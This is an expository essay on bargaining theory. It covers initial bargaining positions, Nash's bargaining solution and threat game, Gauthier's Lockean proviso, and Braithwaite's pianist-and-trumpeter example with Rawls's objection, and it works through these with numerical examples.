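# Initial bargaining positions, the Lockean proviso and threat advantage

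## What is an initial bargaining position, and why does it decide who gets what?

Two parties who can do better together than apart still have to agree on how to divide the gain. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, is the study of that division. Its textbook cases are a wage negotiation between an employer and a union, trade between two states, and a sale between one seller and one buyer. Moral philosophers have since applied it to the rules of a whole society. In all of these cases, the terms depend on what each side would have if talks failed. For example, a union with a large strike fund can hold out for more than one with an empty fund.

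The disagreement point is the set of payoffs the parties would get without an agreement. The philosopher David Gauthier used a narrower term, the initial bargaining position, for the disagreement point from which a fair and rational bargain starts. He distinguished the two because, if one side can rob the other, the weaker side faces robbery without a deal, and a bargain that starts from there rewards the stronger side for its ability to rob. Gauthier thought no rational person would willingly keep such a bargain. Others think he was describing the world as he wanted it to be.

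### Utility, agreements and surplus

The standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He assumed two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's tastes. The model uses a number, called utility, to represent how strongly a person prefers an outcome, measured by the gambles he or she would accept. Nash used the example of a Mr Smith who may get a Buick or a Cadillac. If Smith likes the Cadillac best and no car least, these outcomes can be given utilities of 1 and 0. If he finds a Buick for certain exactly as good as a 60% chance of the Cadillac and a 40% chance of no car, the Buick has a utility of 0.6.

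The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we double all of Smith's numbers, or add ten to each, they still represent the same preferences. So if Smith has a utility of 5 and Jones has a utility of 3, we can't infer which of them is happier.

Each possible agreement gives each of the two parties some utility, so one can plot it as a point on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. The parties can also agree to draw lots between two agreements, which adds the straight line between their points, so the whole set has no dents or holes. An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. These agreements form the upper right edge of the set. Rational bargainers have no reason to settle for an agreement below that edge, but there are usually many agreements on it, and moving from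 one to another makes one party better off and the other worse off.

The cooperative surplus is what the parties can gain together beyond the disagreement point. Its size depends on which disagreement point we choose, and it is easy to choose one without noticing. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, describes the surplus in Gauthier's theory as the benefit of cooperation over what people might have produced by their own efforts, without interacting. Measuring from a state of mutual raiding instead would give a different surplus.

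### Nash's formula

Nash asked what conditions a reasonable agreement should meet, and found that only one agreement satisfies all four of his conditions. The agreement should be Pareto-optimal. If the two parties' situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Changing the scale used to measure a party's utility should not change the agreement. If the parties would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the options they rejected are removed. Critics have attacked this last condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, more than the others.

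The only rule that satisfies all four is the Nash bargaining solution. Write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities the parties get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get without one. Among the agreements that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff, the solution is the one that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

which is the product of the two parties' gains.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product, sets both disagreement payoffs to zero, and rescales the utilities so that each party gains exactly 1 from that agreement. No available agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the agreement at (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not have been the maximum. So the set of agreements fits inside a symmetrical square, one side of which lies along the line where the gains add up to 2. If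 everything in that square were available, symmetry and Pareto-optimality would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points should not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

Nash applied the rule to two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned to these objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. The two utility scales use unrelated units, so these numbers don't show that Bill gained more than Jack.

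Things get simpler when the parties have money and each one's utility rises in step with the amount it holds. They can then transfer utility one for one. Let T be the total they can produce together. The surplus is T − d₁ − d₂. If the first party takes an amount x of it, the product of the gains is x multiplied by the surplus minus x, which is greatest when x is exactly half the surplus. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so the first party ends up with

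u₁ = d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = T/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

In the right-hand version, a party receives half of the total, plus half of the difference between its own disagreement payoff and the other side's. A party can therefore gain one unit either by raising its own disagreement payoff by two units or by lowering the other side's by two.

There is some dispute about the formula's purpose. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Social Contract II* (1988), denies that it has any merit as an ethical principle and treats it as a prediction of what self-interested people would settle for under ideal conditions. He prefers to support this reading with a model by Ariel Rubinstein in which the parties take turns making offers and delay leaves both worse off. As the time between offers approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's, with a smaller share for whichever party is less patient. The same kind of model also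 bears on where to place the disagreement point. In a wage dispute, it could be the impasse point, which is what workers and owners get during a strike, or the outside option, which is what each gets by leaving for good. Economists had traditionally used the outside option. In Binmore's analysis, the impasse point belongs in the formula, and the outside option matters only as the minimum a party must get from any deal.

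### Strong and Weak

Suppose two parties, Strong and Weak, can produce 100 together and can transfer utility one for one. What would each have without an agreement? Three answers have serious defenders.

If Strong and Weak had nothing to do with each other, Strong would have 20 and Weak would have 10. This is the non-interaction baseline. If they interact without an agreement, and each does the best it can for itself, Strong takes what Weak grows or makes. Strong then has 30 and Weak has 2, which is the noncooperative outcome. Strong could also commit itself in advance to hurting Weak badly if the talks fail, even if doing so also hurts Strong. If the talks then fail, Strong has 25 and Weak has −20. Theorists call this the threat point.

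| Baseline | Strong and Weak without agreement | Cooperative surplus | Strong and Weak after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interaction | 20 and 10 | 70 | 55 and 45 |
| Noncooperative outcome | 30 and 2 | 68 | 64 and 36 |
| Threat point | 25 and −20 | 95 | 72.5 and 27.5 |

The two parties split the surplus equally in every row. Gauthier's own rule, minimax relative concession, would give the same splits in a case this simple. The parties also do the same work and produce the same 100 in every row. Yet Weak's share falls by 17.5, from 45 in the top row to 27.5 in the bottom one, only because what would have happened without a deal is different.

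In the bottom row, Strong's fallback is 25, compared with 30 under ordinary predation, but Strong still ends up with more because Weak's fallback has dropped by 22. Strong's threat advantage is the extra share it gets because it can hurt Weak with less loss to itself than Weak would suffer by hurting Strong. Weak gains 47.5 from the agreement in this row, more than in either of the others, so judged by gains alone, this would look like Weak's best deal.

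In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) defends a starting point of the first kind, arguing that nobody should bargain from an advantage gained by making others worse off. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the economist James Buchanan starts from the second, the "natural distribution" that people in an anarchic society reach after wasting resources on predation and defence. Nash, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), and later the economist John Harsanyi used the third, in which the threats available to each side help determine the terms.

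The problem does not arise in Nash's earlier paper, from 1950, because he considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Under that restriction Strong cannot raid Weak or carry out a threat, so the second and third baselines are the same as the first. The baselines differ once one party can affect the other without consent, as in most of politics and a good deal of commerce.

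### What Gauthier wanted from a bargain

Gauthier became interested in this through the old question in moral philosophy of why a person who cares only about their own aims should accept any moral limit on pursuing them. He sketched his answer some years before the book, in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (1979), which describes several factories that each save money by releasing waste into the air. Each also suffers from the others' smoke, and the total damage may exceed the total saving. No factory gains by stopping alone, but all of them could gain from a suitable agreement to stop. For Gauthier, the limits that morality can justify to self-interested agents are the ones they would agree to in such situations. The agreement is hypothetical. Because he wanted to derive moral reasons from premises with no moral content, he could not assume that the factories care about fairness.

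A theory of this sort needs a starting point, a rule of division and a reason to comply. It needs a starting point because people can only gain or lose by an agreement relative to something. It needs a rule of division because many different agreements would leave everyone better off. Some of the factory owners barely notice the smoke or would have to spend a lot to clean up, so the others will have to compensate them, and the rule determines how much. It needs a reason to comply because each owner would most like the others to stop polluting while their own factory carries on, and agreeing to stop does not by itself change that.

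Gauthier bases the reason to keep agreements on which disposition benefits an agent more. A straightforward maximizer breaks an agreement whenever doing so brings more utility. A constrained maximizer is disposed to keep fair agreements with others so disposed, even when breaking them would bring more. If other people can recognize a straightforward maximizer, they will not make agreements with it, and it will miss the gains that constrained maximizers make with one another, even though it seems to do better on any single occasion. Gauthier argued that constraint is the more beneficial disposition under some substantial conditions, namely that constrained maximizers form a significant part of the population, can usually recognize each other, and seldom mistake a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one. Binmore rejects the argument altogether, because he sees no way for people to bind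 their own future conduct without some mechanism to enforce the commitment. He thinks that only agreements which are already in everyone's interest to keep will last.

Gauthier had trouble with the starting point from the beginning. In 1979 he held that the justice of an agreement is relative to a baseline which is itself neither just nor unjust, and he illustrated where this might lead by imagining a planet with two islands. The Purple People have a well-ordered and prosperous society, while the Green People live in squalor and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and find that they could wipe them out without risking serious retaliation. One party among the Purples, whom Gauthier called Hobbists after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, reasons that without an agreement the best course for the Purples is to eliminate the Greens and take their resources. If that is the baseline,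 the Greens have nothing to offer that the Purples could not take anyway, so there is no surplus to bargain over.

Gauthier could not accept this. He thought the Purples should either cooperate with the Greens from their present positions or leave them alone. But he admitted that he had no reply to the Hobbists without some constraint on the baseline. By 1986 he had made one such constraint, the Lockean proviso, central to his theory. It forbids bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens another's. He took its base point to be what each party could expect if the other were absent, so his starting point for Strong and Weak is (20, 10) rather than (30, 2).

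Critics have asked what entitles Gauthier to his starting point. He held that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning 1990, *Right constraints*). Lehning agrees that an unfair start is likely to lead to an unfair result, but objects that Gauthier bases morals on agreement without having the bargainers agree to the starting point. The proviso sets each person's rights before bargaining begins, and Lehning would have preferred a prior agreement on the rights themselves. Binmore is uneasy because he thinks an initial bargaining position should follow inevitably from a description of the bargainers' situation, not from a theorist's choice.

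Both complaints reflect a dilemma described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*. If the theorist uses a moral norm to limit the starting point, that norm did not come from the agreement, and it is unclear how much the agreement contributes. If the theorist sets no limits, the result may be a distribution based on what the political philosopher John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier tried to escape the dilemma by arguing that rationality itself requires the proviso. For that argument to succeed, he has to give Strong a self-interested reason to accept 55 when a bargain from the noncooperative outcome would bring it 64.

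## How does the power to threaten turn into a larger share?

Strong's share rises from 64 to 72.5 when it replaces ordinary raiding with a threat that would also hurt Strong. Nash explained how this works in his 1953 paper. In an early version from 1950, he had already derived the solution both from a list of axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The model shows more clearly where the extra 8.5 comes from.

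### Threats first, demands second

Each party first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The parties then tell each other their threats. Next, each demands an amount of utility without knowing the other's demand. If some available agreement gives both at least what they asked for, each gets its demand. Otherwise both have to carry out their threats, and the resulting payoffs are the disagreement point.

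Nash made the threats binding because a party usually does not want to carry out its threat once talks have failed. By then, doing so would harm the party and gain it nothing. Many later critics doubt that bargainers can bind themselves in this way, or think that the other side could refuse to respond.

The game is easiest to solve from the end. Suppose the parties have chosen their threats and there is a surplus of 95 to share. Each party's best demand is whatever it expects the other to leave, so Weak should demand 35 if it expects Strong to demand 60, and 75 if it expects Strong to demand 20. Any division of the 95 is therefore an equilibrium, and the theory so far doesn't predict which one the parties will reach. Nash solved this by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible.

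Binmore gives the following argument. Let x and y be the two parties' demands, measured from the disagreement point, and let p(x, y) be the probability that the demands are compatible. The first party chooses x to maximize x × p(x, y), and the second chooses y to maximize y × p(x, y). At each party's best demand, asking for 1% more lowers the probability of getting it by 1%. Raising one demand by 1% and lowering the other by 1% therefore leaves the probability unchanged. On the edge of the set of agreements, the parties can trade 1% for 1% only where the product of their gains is largest. This point is the Nash bargaining solution, and the demands approach it as the uncertainty shrinks.

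Both parties can foresee this when they choose their threats. With transferable utility, the first party will end up with T/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ is its own disagreement payoff and d₂ is the other party's. Its threat doesn't affect the total, T, so it should choose the threat that makes d₁ − d₂ as large as possible. The second party should make that difference as small as possible. They are therefore playing a zero-sum game over the difference in their disagreement payoffs, although neither expects a breakdown. John von Neumann had proved that every finite game of this kind has a value v, which the first party can guarantee itself on average and the second can stop it from exceeding. The final shares are (T + v)/2 and (T − v)/2.

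In the example, suppose Strong can raid Weak or destroy what Weak has, and Weak can keep working or fight back. The table gives Strong's payoff, then Weak's, then the difference.

| | Weak keeps working | Weak fights back |
|---|---|---|
| Strong raids | 30 and 2 (28) | 27 and −4 (31) |
| Strong destroys | 25 and −20 (45) | 23 and −24 (47) |

If Strong and Weak could neither make agreements nor commit themselves, Strong would raid and Weak would keep working, because each gets more that way whatever the other does. This is the noncooperative outcome of 30 and 2.

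In the threat game, the parties compare the differences in brackets. Destroying gives Strong a larger difference in both columns. Fighting back would increase it further, because in this example Weak loses more by fighting than Strong does. So Strong threatens to destroy, Weak threatens only to carry on, and v is 45. Strong gets 72.5 and Weak gets 27.5. Destroying instead of raiding lowers Strong's fallback by 5 and Weak's by 22, so Strong's share rises by half the net change, (22 − 5)/2 = 8.5.

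With transferable utility, a threat is worth making whenever carrying it out would reduce the other side's payoff by more than one's own. If Strong had to give up 23 to reduce Weak's payoff by 22, making the threat would lower Strong's share by half a unit. Strong destroys nothing in equilibrium, but its threat still lowers Weak's share by 8.5.

When utility is not transferable, the test depends on the rate at which the parties can trade utility at the agreement they reach. If Weak would have to give up 3 units there for Strong to gain one, Strong should make a threat that would lower its own utility by one unit only if the threat would lower Weak's by more than 3. This test is harder to apply because the rate depends on the agreement, which depends on the threats. Nash showed that the game still has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs.

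In his derivation from axioms, Nash assumed that a party can never do better by having fewer threats to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) recounts how the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people in a conflict can gain by limiting their own options. The two claims are consistent because the people Schelling described limit their options in order to commit themselves. In Nash's game everyone can already do that, so giving up options brings no further benefit.

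### Who should concede next?

Harsanyi defended the same starting point with an argument about concessions. According to Binmore, he revived an idea that Frederik Zeuthen, a Danish economist, had published in 1930. Suppose each party has made a proposal, and each must decide whether to hold out for its own or accept the other's. Holding out risks a breakdown. The highest probability of breakdown that a party would accept is

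(own proposal − other's proposal) / (own proposal − disagreement payoff)

where all three terms are that party's own utilities. Zeuthen's principle is that the party with the lower number should make the next concession, because it is less willing to risk a conflict.

Suppose Strong proposes 75 for itself and 25 for Weak, while Weak proposes 60 for Strong and 40 for itself. If a breakdown would lead to raiding, Strong would accept a risk of breakdown of up to 15/45, or 33%, and Weak would accept up to 15/38, or 39%. Strong has the lower limit, so it has to concede. If Strong has committed itself to destroying what Weak has, the limits become 15/50, or 30%, for Strong and 15/60, or 25%, for Weak, so Weak has to concede even though neither proposal has changed. The party with the lower limit is always the one whose proposal gives the smaller product of the two parties' gains, so repeated concessions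 lead to Nash's solution.

On this view, the starting point has to reflect what the parties can do to each other, because each weighs this when deciding whether to hold out. If Weak assumed that a breakdown would leave it with 2, when it would really leave it with −20, it would misjudge its own risk. For the bargain not to reflect Strong's threat, at least one of them would have to overlook something both know.

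This is a good reason for rational bargainers to take a binding threat into account. It is less clear why the party with the lower limit must give way, since it might hold out in the hope that the other will concede first. Binmore calls Zeuthen's principle obsolete and thinks game theory no longer needs assumptions about bargainers' psychology. Harsanyi did not use bargaining power to settle moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Rawls as someone who based the social contract on an unbiased choice that a single person could in principle make.

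### Threat advantage without strength

Strong has the threat advantage in the example because it can destroy a lot while losing little itself, not because it is richer or better armed. Suppose Weak could set fire to Strong's stores, and that doing so would reduce Weak's payoff by 1 and Strong's by 15, whatever else happens. If both carry out their threats, Strong now has 10 and Weak has −21. The difference falls from 45 to 31, and the shares become 65.5 and 34.5. Weak's share rises by 7, even though Weak is no more productive and its own fallback is slightly worse than before.

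If Strong would lose 50 in the fire instead of 15, Strong would have −25 after a breakdown and Weak would still have −21. The difference is −4, so Strong gets 48 and Weak gets 52. Weak now has the larger share, even though it could produce only half as much as Strong if they lived apart and Strong can still ruin it. Being rich can be a disadvantage here, because a party with large stores could lose more in a fire.

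Threat advantage also differs from bargaining skill. Nash assumed equally skilled bargainers, so Strong does not get 72.5 by bluffing or by talking better.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

The best-known example of threat advantage, which involves no violence, comes from Richard Braithwaite's 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics, and he thought it might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences.

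Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, imagined two neighbours who can hear each other through the wall. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. Each evening, each of them can play or keep quiet. The encyclopedia gives their utilities on scales from 0 to 1. Multiplying Luke's by 6 and Matthew's by 9 turns them into whole numbers without changing what they represent:

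| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 0 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1 | 0 |
| Only Luke plays | 6 | 2 |
| Only Matthew plays | 3 | 9 |

Each man likes playing alone best and listening to the other second best. Luke would rather have silence than both instruments at once, and Matthew has the opposite preference.

In the sensible agreements, they take turns. If Luke plays on a fraction x of the evenings and Matthew plays on the rest, Luke's average utility is 3 + 3x and Matthew's is 9 − 7x. Each can threaten to play every evening regardless. If Matthew joins in while Luke is playing, Matthew loses 1, a ninth of his scale, and Luke falls from the top of his scale to the bottom. If Luke joins in while Matthew is playing, Luke loses 3, half of his scale, and Matthew still gets slightly more than his worst outcome. So Matthew has the threat advantage.

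With noise as the disagreement point, Nash's rule maximizes (3 + 3x) × (8 − 7x). The maximum is at x = 1/14, so Luke plays one evening in fourteen. Giving Luke an extra evening raises his utility by 3 units and lowers Matthew's by 7. Nash's rule uses only this rate of trade and does not compare the two men's utilities.

Braithwaite wanted to advise the neighbours on what would be fair, and he thought this required a common unit. He considered two strategies each man might use if they could not agree. A prudential strategy guarantees a man the highest possible average whatever his neighbour does. Luke would play on a random quarter of the evenings, and Matthew on a fifth. A counter-prudential strategy holds the neighbour's average down as far as possible. Luke would play nine evenings in ten, and Matthew five in eight.

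If Matthew sticks to his prudential strategy and Luke switches to the counter-prudential one, Luke gains 2.21 units. If Luke sticks to his prudential strategy and Matthew switches, Matthew gains 2.76. Braithwaite took these gains to be equally large, which makes one of Luke's units worth 1.25 of Matthew's.

The rest works like the threat game with transferable utility. Luke wants to maximize 1.25 times his own payoff minus Matthew's payoff, and Matthew wants to minimize it. Both do best by threatening to play every evening, which gives a difference of −1. They should then move to the turn-taking agreement with the same difference:

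1.25 × (3 + 3x) − (9 − 7x) = −1

This gives x = 17/43. Out of every 43 evenings, Luke plays on 17 and Matthew on 26.

The split comes entirely from what would happen without an agreement. If failure to agree meant silence, the difference would be 1.25 instead of −1, and the same equation would give x = 26/43. The two men would swap shares exactly, although neither would enjoy his own playing any more or less than before. The next table shows that other rules are also sensitive to the fallback. It includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain and matches Gauthier's rule when there are only two parties.

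| Luke's share of the evenings | If disagreement means noise | If disagreement means silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7% | 31% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36% | 44% |
| Braithwaite | 40% | 60% |

Braithwaite's result depends heavily on his common unit, and his argument for the unit is mostly geometrical. He noticed that the neighbours' situation has the same structure as a parabola, and he derived the unit from the parabola's symmetries. This would probably not satisfy Luke, because it justifies Matthew's nine extra evenings partly by the fact that Matthew minds a racket less and partly by a fact about parabolas.

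### Rawls's objection

Rawls discussed the neighbours in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He thought that people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their disputes by force and cunning. Such principles therefore have to rank people's claims by features that do not depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate others. A rule that gives Matthew more evenings because he can stand the noise does not meet this requirement.

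Rawls also changed the example to make the problem worse. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke, now a violinist, plays or not. Then nothing Luke does can help or hurt Matthew, so Luke has nothing to bargain with. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is fair for Matthew to play every evening. Rawls concluded that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable starting point. He did not think bargaining theory could find one by taking people's preferences and circumstances as given. His own starting point, the original position, is an imagined choice of principles by people who do not know their place in society.

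The drummer is a more awkward case than the trumpeter because he threatens nobody. He does what he would have done if Luke had never moved in, so a ban on threats would not help Luke much. The objection also applies to advantages that come from not needing the other person. Starting from what each neighbour would have in the other's absence, as Gauthier's theory suggests, would not help either, because each would then start with every evening to himself, which they cannot both have.

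One reply to Rawls is that many accepted institutions reward bargaining power. Wages depend partly on how long each side could survive a strike, and the price of a house depends on how badly the seller needs to move. Few people think that all such wages and prices are unjust. A more theoretical version of the reply is that if the purpose of morality is to resolve conflicts in ways that benefit everyone, its terms have to reflect the parties' power, because otherwise the powerful would do better without it.

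These institutions restrict what people may threaten. In most countries a union may strike but not burn down the factory, and a buyer may walk away from a house but not break its windows. Nash's threat game rewards any bargaining power a party has, but these cases support rewarding only some kinds, mainly the power to withhold one's own cooperation.

The theoretical version proves less than it seems to, because the need to benefit everyone sets only a minimum for each party. If predation would leave Strong with 30 and Weak with 2, both gain from any agreement that gives Strong more than 30 and Weak more than 2. Splits of 55 and 45 or 35 and 65 both qualify, so the division of the 68 units above the two minimums is still undecided. It takes a further argument to show that Strong should receive half of the 68, let alone that it should first be able to enlarge the surplus by threatening something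 worse than predation.

Binmore replies differently, arguing that people who reject the Nash solution as unfair have mistaken a prediction for an ethical principle. Moral judgements require comparisons between different people's utilities, and Nash's axioms rule these out. He blames the confusion partly on the mathematician Howard Raiffa, who in 1953 compared Nash's axioms with others as candidates for a fair arbitration scheme. Braithwaite built on Raiffa's work.

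Rawls's objection does not apply to Nash if the solution is treated as a prediction, but it still applies to Braithwaite, who was telling the neighbours what would be fair. The threat point is open to challenge even in a prediction, because Binmore does not expect threats to shift the starting point unless something enforces the parties' commitments. While a firm's managers and workers argue over how to share the gains from a reform, for instance, the firm carries on as before. Binmore would therefore start from the present arrangement, not from the much worse situation that would follow if one side walked out for good.

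Rawls rejects the threat point because it is unjust, and Binmore because it is usually inaccurate. Gauthier cannot easily adopt either position, because he needs a starting point that is both rational to accept and morally justified.

### Attempts to repair the starting point

Some philosophers have tried to answer Rawls while still using bargaining theory. The simplest method is to guarantee each party a minimum payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work by Michael Moehler, who adds such a minimum to Nash's rule. If Weak's minimum were 35, Strong could not lower Weak's payoff to 27.5 by threatening destruction. Strong could still gain by using threats to lower it to 35, however, and someone has to decide how high the minimum should be.

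Studtmann's *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* (2025) makes the disagreement point itself a moral choice. He proposes a moral rule that combines elements of Kant's ethics with utilitarian concern for others. Agents who follow it choose the highest disagreement points they can and treat them as rights. Nobody can then threaten to push anyone else below that level, and Studtmann argues that this equalizes bargaining power in the way Rawls's first principle of justice requires. He uses the same moral rule to derive a way of dividing the surplus, which he proves satisfies five fairness conditions, including symmetry and Pareto-optimality. This division is not always possible, so he treats it as an ideal that workable rules such as Nash's can approach.

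This would remove Strong's threat advantage, but only because the agents follow a moral rule before they start to bargain. Rawls could agree with nearly all of this. He objected that a bargain needs a morally acceptable starting point from outside the bargain, and Studtmann supplies one.

Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, find a bargain without threats in Rawls's work. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. On their reading, the parties start from an equal distribution because nobody deserves their talents. Anyone who dislikes what the others propose can fall back on that distribution. The parties then look for changes that make everyone better off, and choose the most equal of the Pareto-optimal results. Nobody can threaten the others with anything worse than an equal share.

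The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this argument undermines itself. Suppose talented people would produce more if they were paid more, and that everyone would then be better off than under the original equality. If the talented are willing to work as hard for the same pay as everyone else as they would for higher pay, there may also be an equal distribution in which everyone is better off than at the start. Anyone who thought equality was the just starting point should prefer that equal distribution. Fisher and McClennen reply that there would then be another, unequal distribution that is better still for the talented and no worse for the others, so insisting on equality would be irrational. But they do not show that such a distribution must exist, and it cannot exist if Cohen's improved equality is already Pareto-optimal, as he supposed it could be.

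They also appeal to the philosopher Brian Barry's argument that the freedom to choose one's occupation is a basic liberty, so justice cannot force the talented to work for less. This may be right, but the talented then get more because they can refuse to do the work at ordinary pay, which is a kind of bargaining power. This power is much milder than Strong's and resembles a strike more than a raid, but the equal starting point has not removed it.

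### When groups can threaten

With more than two parties, some of them can threaten to leave together. An individual's fallback is subtracted before the rest is shared out, but Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, argue that group threats work differently. Their solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over their individual disagreement payoffs, considering only agreements that no smaller group would block. A group blocks an agreement if it can leave and make all of its members better off. A group's threat therefore has no effect unless the agreement would otherwise give the group a reason to leave.

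Suppose A, B and C can produce 100 together, A and B can produce 80 without C, and every other group or individual can produce nothing. Without the threat from A and B, each of the three would get 33.3. If A and B left, they would split their 80 equally and get 40 each. Giving one of them 40 is enough to stop them, because a group leaves only if all of its members gain. The most equal agreements that keep them from leaving give 40 to either A or B and 30 to each of the other two, so C loses only 3.3. If A and B could each count 40 as an individual fallback, the three would share the remaining 20 equally, and C would get just 6.7. If A and B could produce only 60 without C, their threat would change nothing, because they would get 30 each by leaving, which is less than 33.3.

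The proof requires one condition that Nash did not use. If the solution selects one of two agreements that no group would block, there must be some way to scale up both agreements, with the groups' threats unchanged, so that the solution still selects the same one. Vohra and Ray think this is a weak requirement. The result depends on it, though, because they also construct a rule that satisfies their other conditions but lets group threats shift the starting point.

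They conclude that Nash's theory sets aside what each side could get alone and splits the rest only because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, though people often regard such a split as fair. Vohra and Ray show that when utility is transferable and everyone's individual disagreement payoff is zero, their solution makes the parties' total payoffs as equal as possible without giving any group a reason to leave. They call this ideal pragmatic egalitarianism. It is closer to what Rawls wanted than Nash's threat game is, but it offers little to Weak, because with two parties the only smaller groups are the individuals themselves, and the theory still subtracts their disagreement payoffs.

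The value of a group's threat also depends on what everyone else would do after it left. In one example, three identical firms form a cartel, and each earns 12 on a convenient scale. A firm that left would earn 16 if the other two stayed together. But those two would earn only 8 each as a pair and 9 each on their own, so they would separate, and the firm that left would also earn 9. Since this is less than the 12 it earns in the cartel, its threat to leave is empty and the cartel survives.

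Three countries trying to limit pollution face the opposite problem. Each country's efforts benefit all three equally, and the cost of further effort rises steeply. If the countries are identical, a full agreement gives each of them 3.46. If one leaves, the other two still gain by cooperating, so the country that left gets most of the benefits while doing less of the work, and it ends up with 3.50. The full agreement's total of 10.39 is too small to give all three countries that much. Threats only change how the total is divided in Nash's two-party game, but here they prevent the full agreement and leave the countries with a total of 9.27.

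## What does Gauthier's Lockean proviso forbid?

Gauthier tried to keep threat advantage out of the initial bargaining position. In chapter VII of *Morals by Agreement*, he rejects both Buchanan's baseline, in which the parties prey on each other, and Harsanyi's, in which they carry out their threats. He replaces them with the Lockean proviso, a ban on taking advantage of other people that began as a rule about land.

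### From Locke to Gauthier

In the late seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke tried to explain how anyone could come to own part of a world that belonged to everyone in common. He argued that people own their labour, so they can acquire unowned land or goods by working on them. But they must not let what they take go to waste, and they must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone who drinks from a river injures nobody, because the next person still has a whole river left.

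If good land is scarce, nobody can take a field and leave an equally good one for everybody else, as they could with water from a river, so Locke's condition would stop people from taking land at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick kept only what he thought was the condition's purpose, ensuring that one person's acquisitions don't leave others worse off. He called this the Lockean proviso. A farmer who fences off a field leaves less land for the neighbours, but they may be no worse off overall if the farm makes food cheaper.

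Gauthier thought a ban on all harm to others was too strict, because people can sometimes avoid harming others only by harming themselves, so he made an exception for those cases. He also extended the proviso from acquiring things to everything people do to one another. Hubin and Lambeth (1988) write in *Providing for Rights* that he was also more ambitious than Locke or Nozick in trying to derive even people's right to their own bodies and labour from the proviso. Locke had given a theological argument for that right.

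### Better and worse than what?

One of Gauthier's two formulations of the proviso bans unnecessary harm. People may not leave others worse off "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". When the exception applies, they must choose the course that harms others least. If they can't avoid some loss to themselves, they may keep it as small as possible.

Gauthier's other formulation is that the proviso "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation ...". Hubin and Lambeth think this is his clearest statement of it.

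He measured better and worse from the non-interaction baseline. Suppose A is considering an action that affects B. Write a₀ for what A could expect if B were absent, and b₀ for what B could expect if A were absent. Write a and b for what they will get if A goes ahead. A betters its own situation through interaction with B if a is greater than a₀, and worsens B's situation if b is less than b₀. A may not do the first by means of the second, so an action is suspect when

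a > a₀ and b < b₀

Raiding violates the proviso because it leaves Strong with 30 instead of 20 and Weak with 2 instead of 10. Destroying what Weak has also violates it, because it leaves Strong with 25 and Weak with −20. If Strong raises its own payoff to 40 by working hard, without touching anything of Weak's, it does nothing wrong, however large the gap between them becomes.

The baseline also explains why the proviso does not require aid. If Weak's crop fails and Strong refuses to share its food, Weak may starve, but Weak would also have starved if Strong had not been there. Gauthier would say that Strong has failed to better Weak's situation but has not worsened it. If the crop failed because Strong stole the seed, Strong would be responsible for the loss.

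The proviso forbids free-riding only when it shifts a burden onto someone else. Suppose a man draws water from a well that his neighbour maintains. If his use adds to the repairs, he violates the proviso, because he saves himself the trouble of digging a well and leaves her with more work than she would have had alone. If his use adds nothing to the repairs, the proviso allows it, because she loses nothing even though he benefits from her work without paying.

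Gauthier treated the bans on unnecessary harm and on profitable harm as equivalent, but only the first covers harm that profits nobody. Suppose Strong commits itself to a threat so destructive that carrying it out would leave Strong with 15 and Weak with −40. Strong would then have less than its 20, so the ban on profitable harm would not apply. The ban on unnecessary harm would apply, because Strong could keep its 20 by leaving Weak alone. Gauthier therefore needs the ban on unnecessary harm to exclude all threats from the starting point.

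Hubin and Lambeth object that the exception, which lets someone harm another to avoid a loss, contains no test of proportion. If Strong can avoid losing 1 only by making Weak lose 100, Strong may do so. Strong has to look for the least harmful way of saving its 1, but it does not have to give the 1 up. Hubin and Lambeth think an adequate proviso would weigh the two losses against each other.

### From the proviso to rights

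To bargain, people need to know what is theirs as well as which actions are forbidden. Gauthier derives what belongs to each person from the proviso in four steps. For each right, he asks whether a person may use the thing in question and whether anyone who interfered would violate the proviso.

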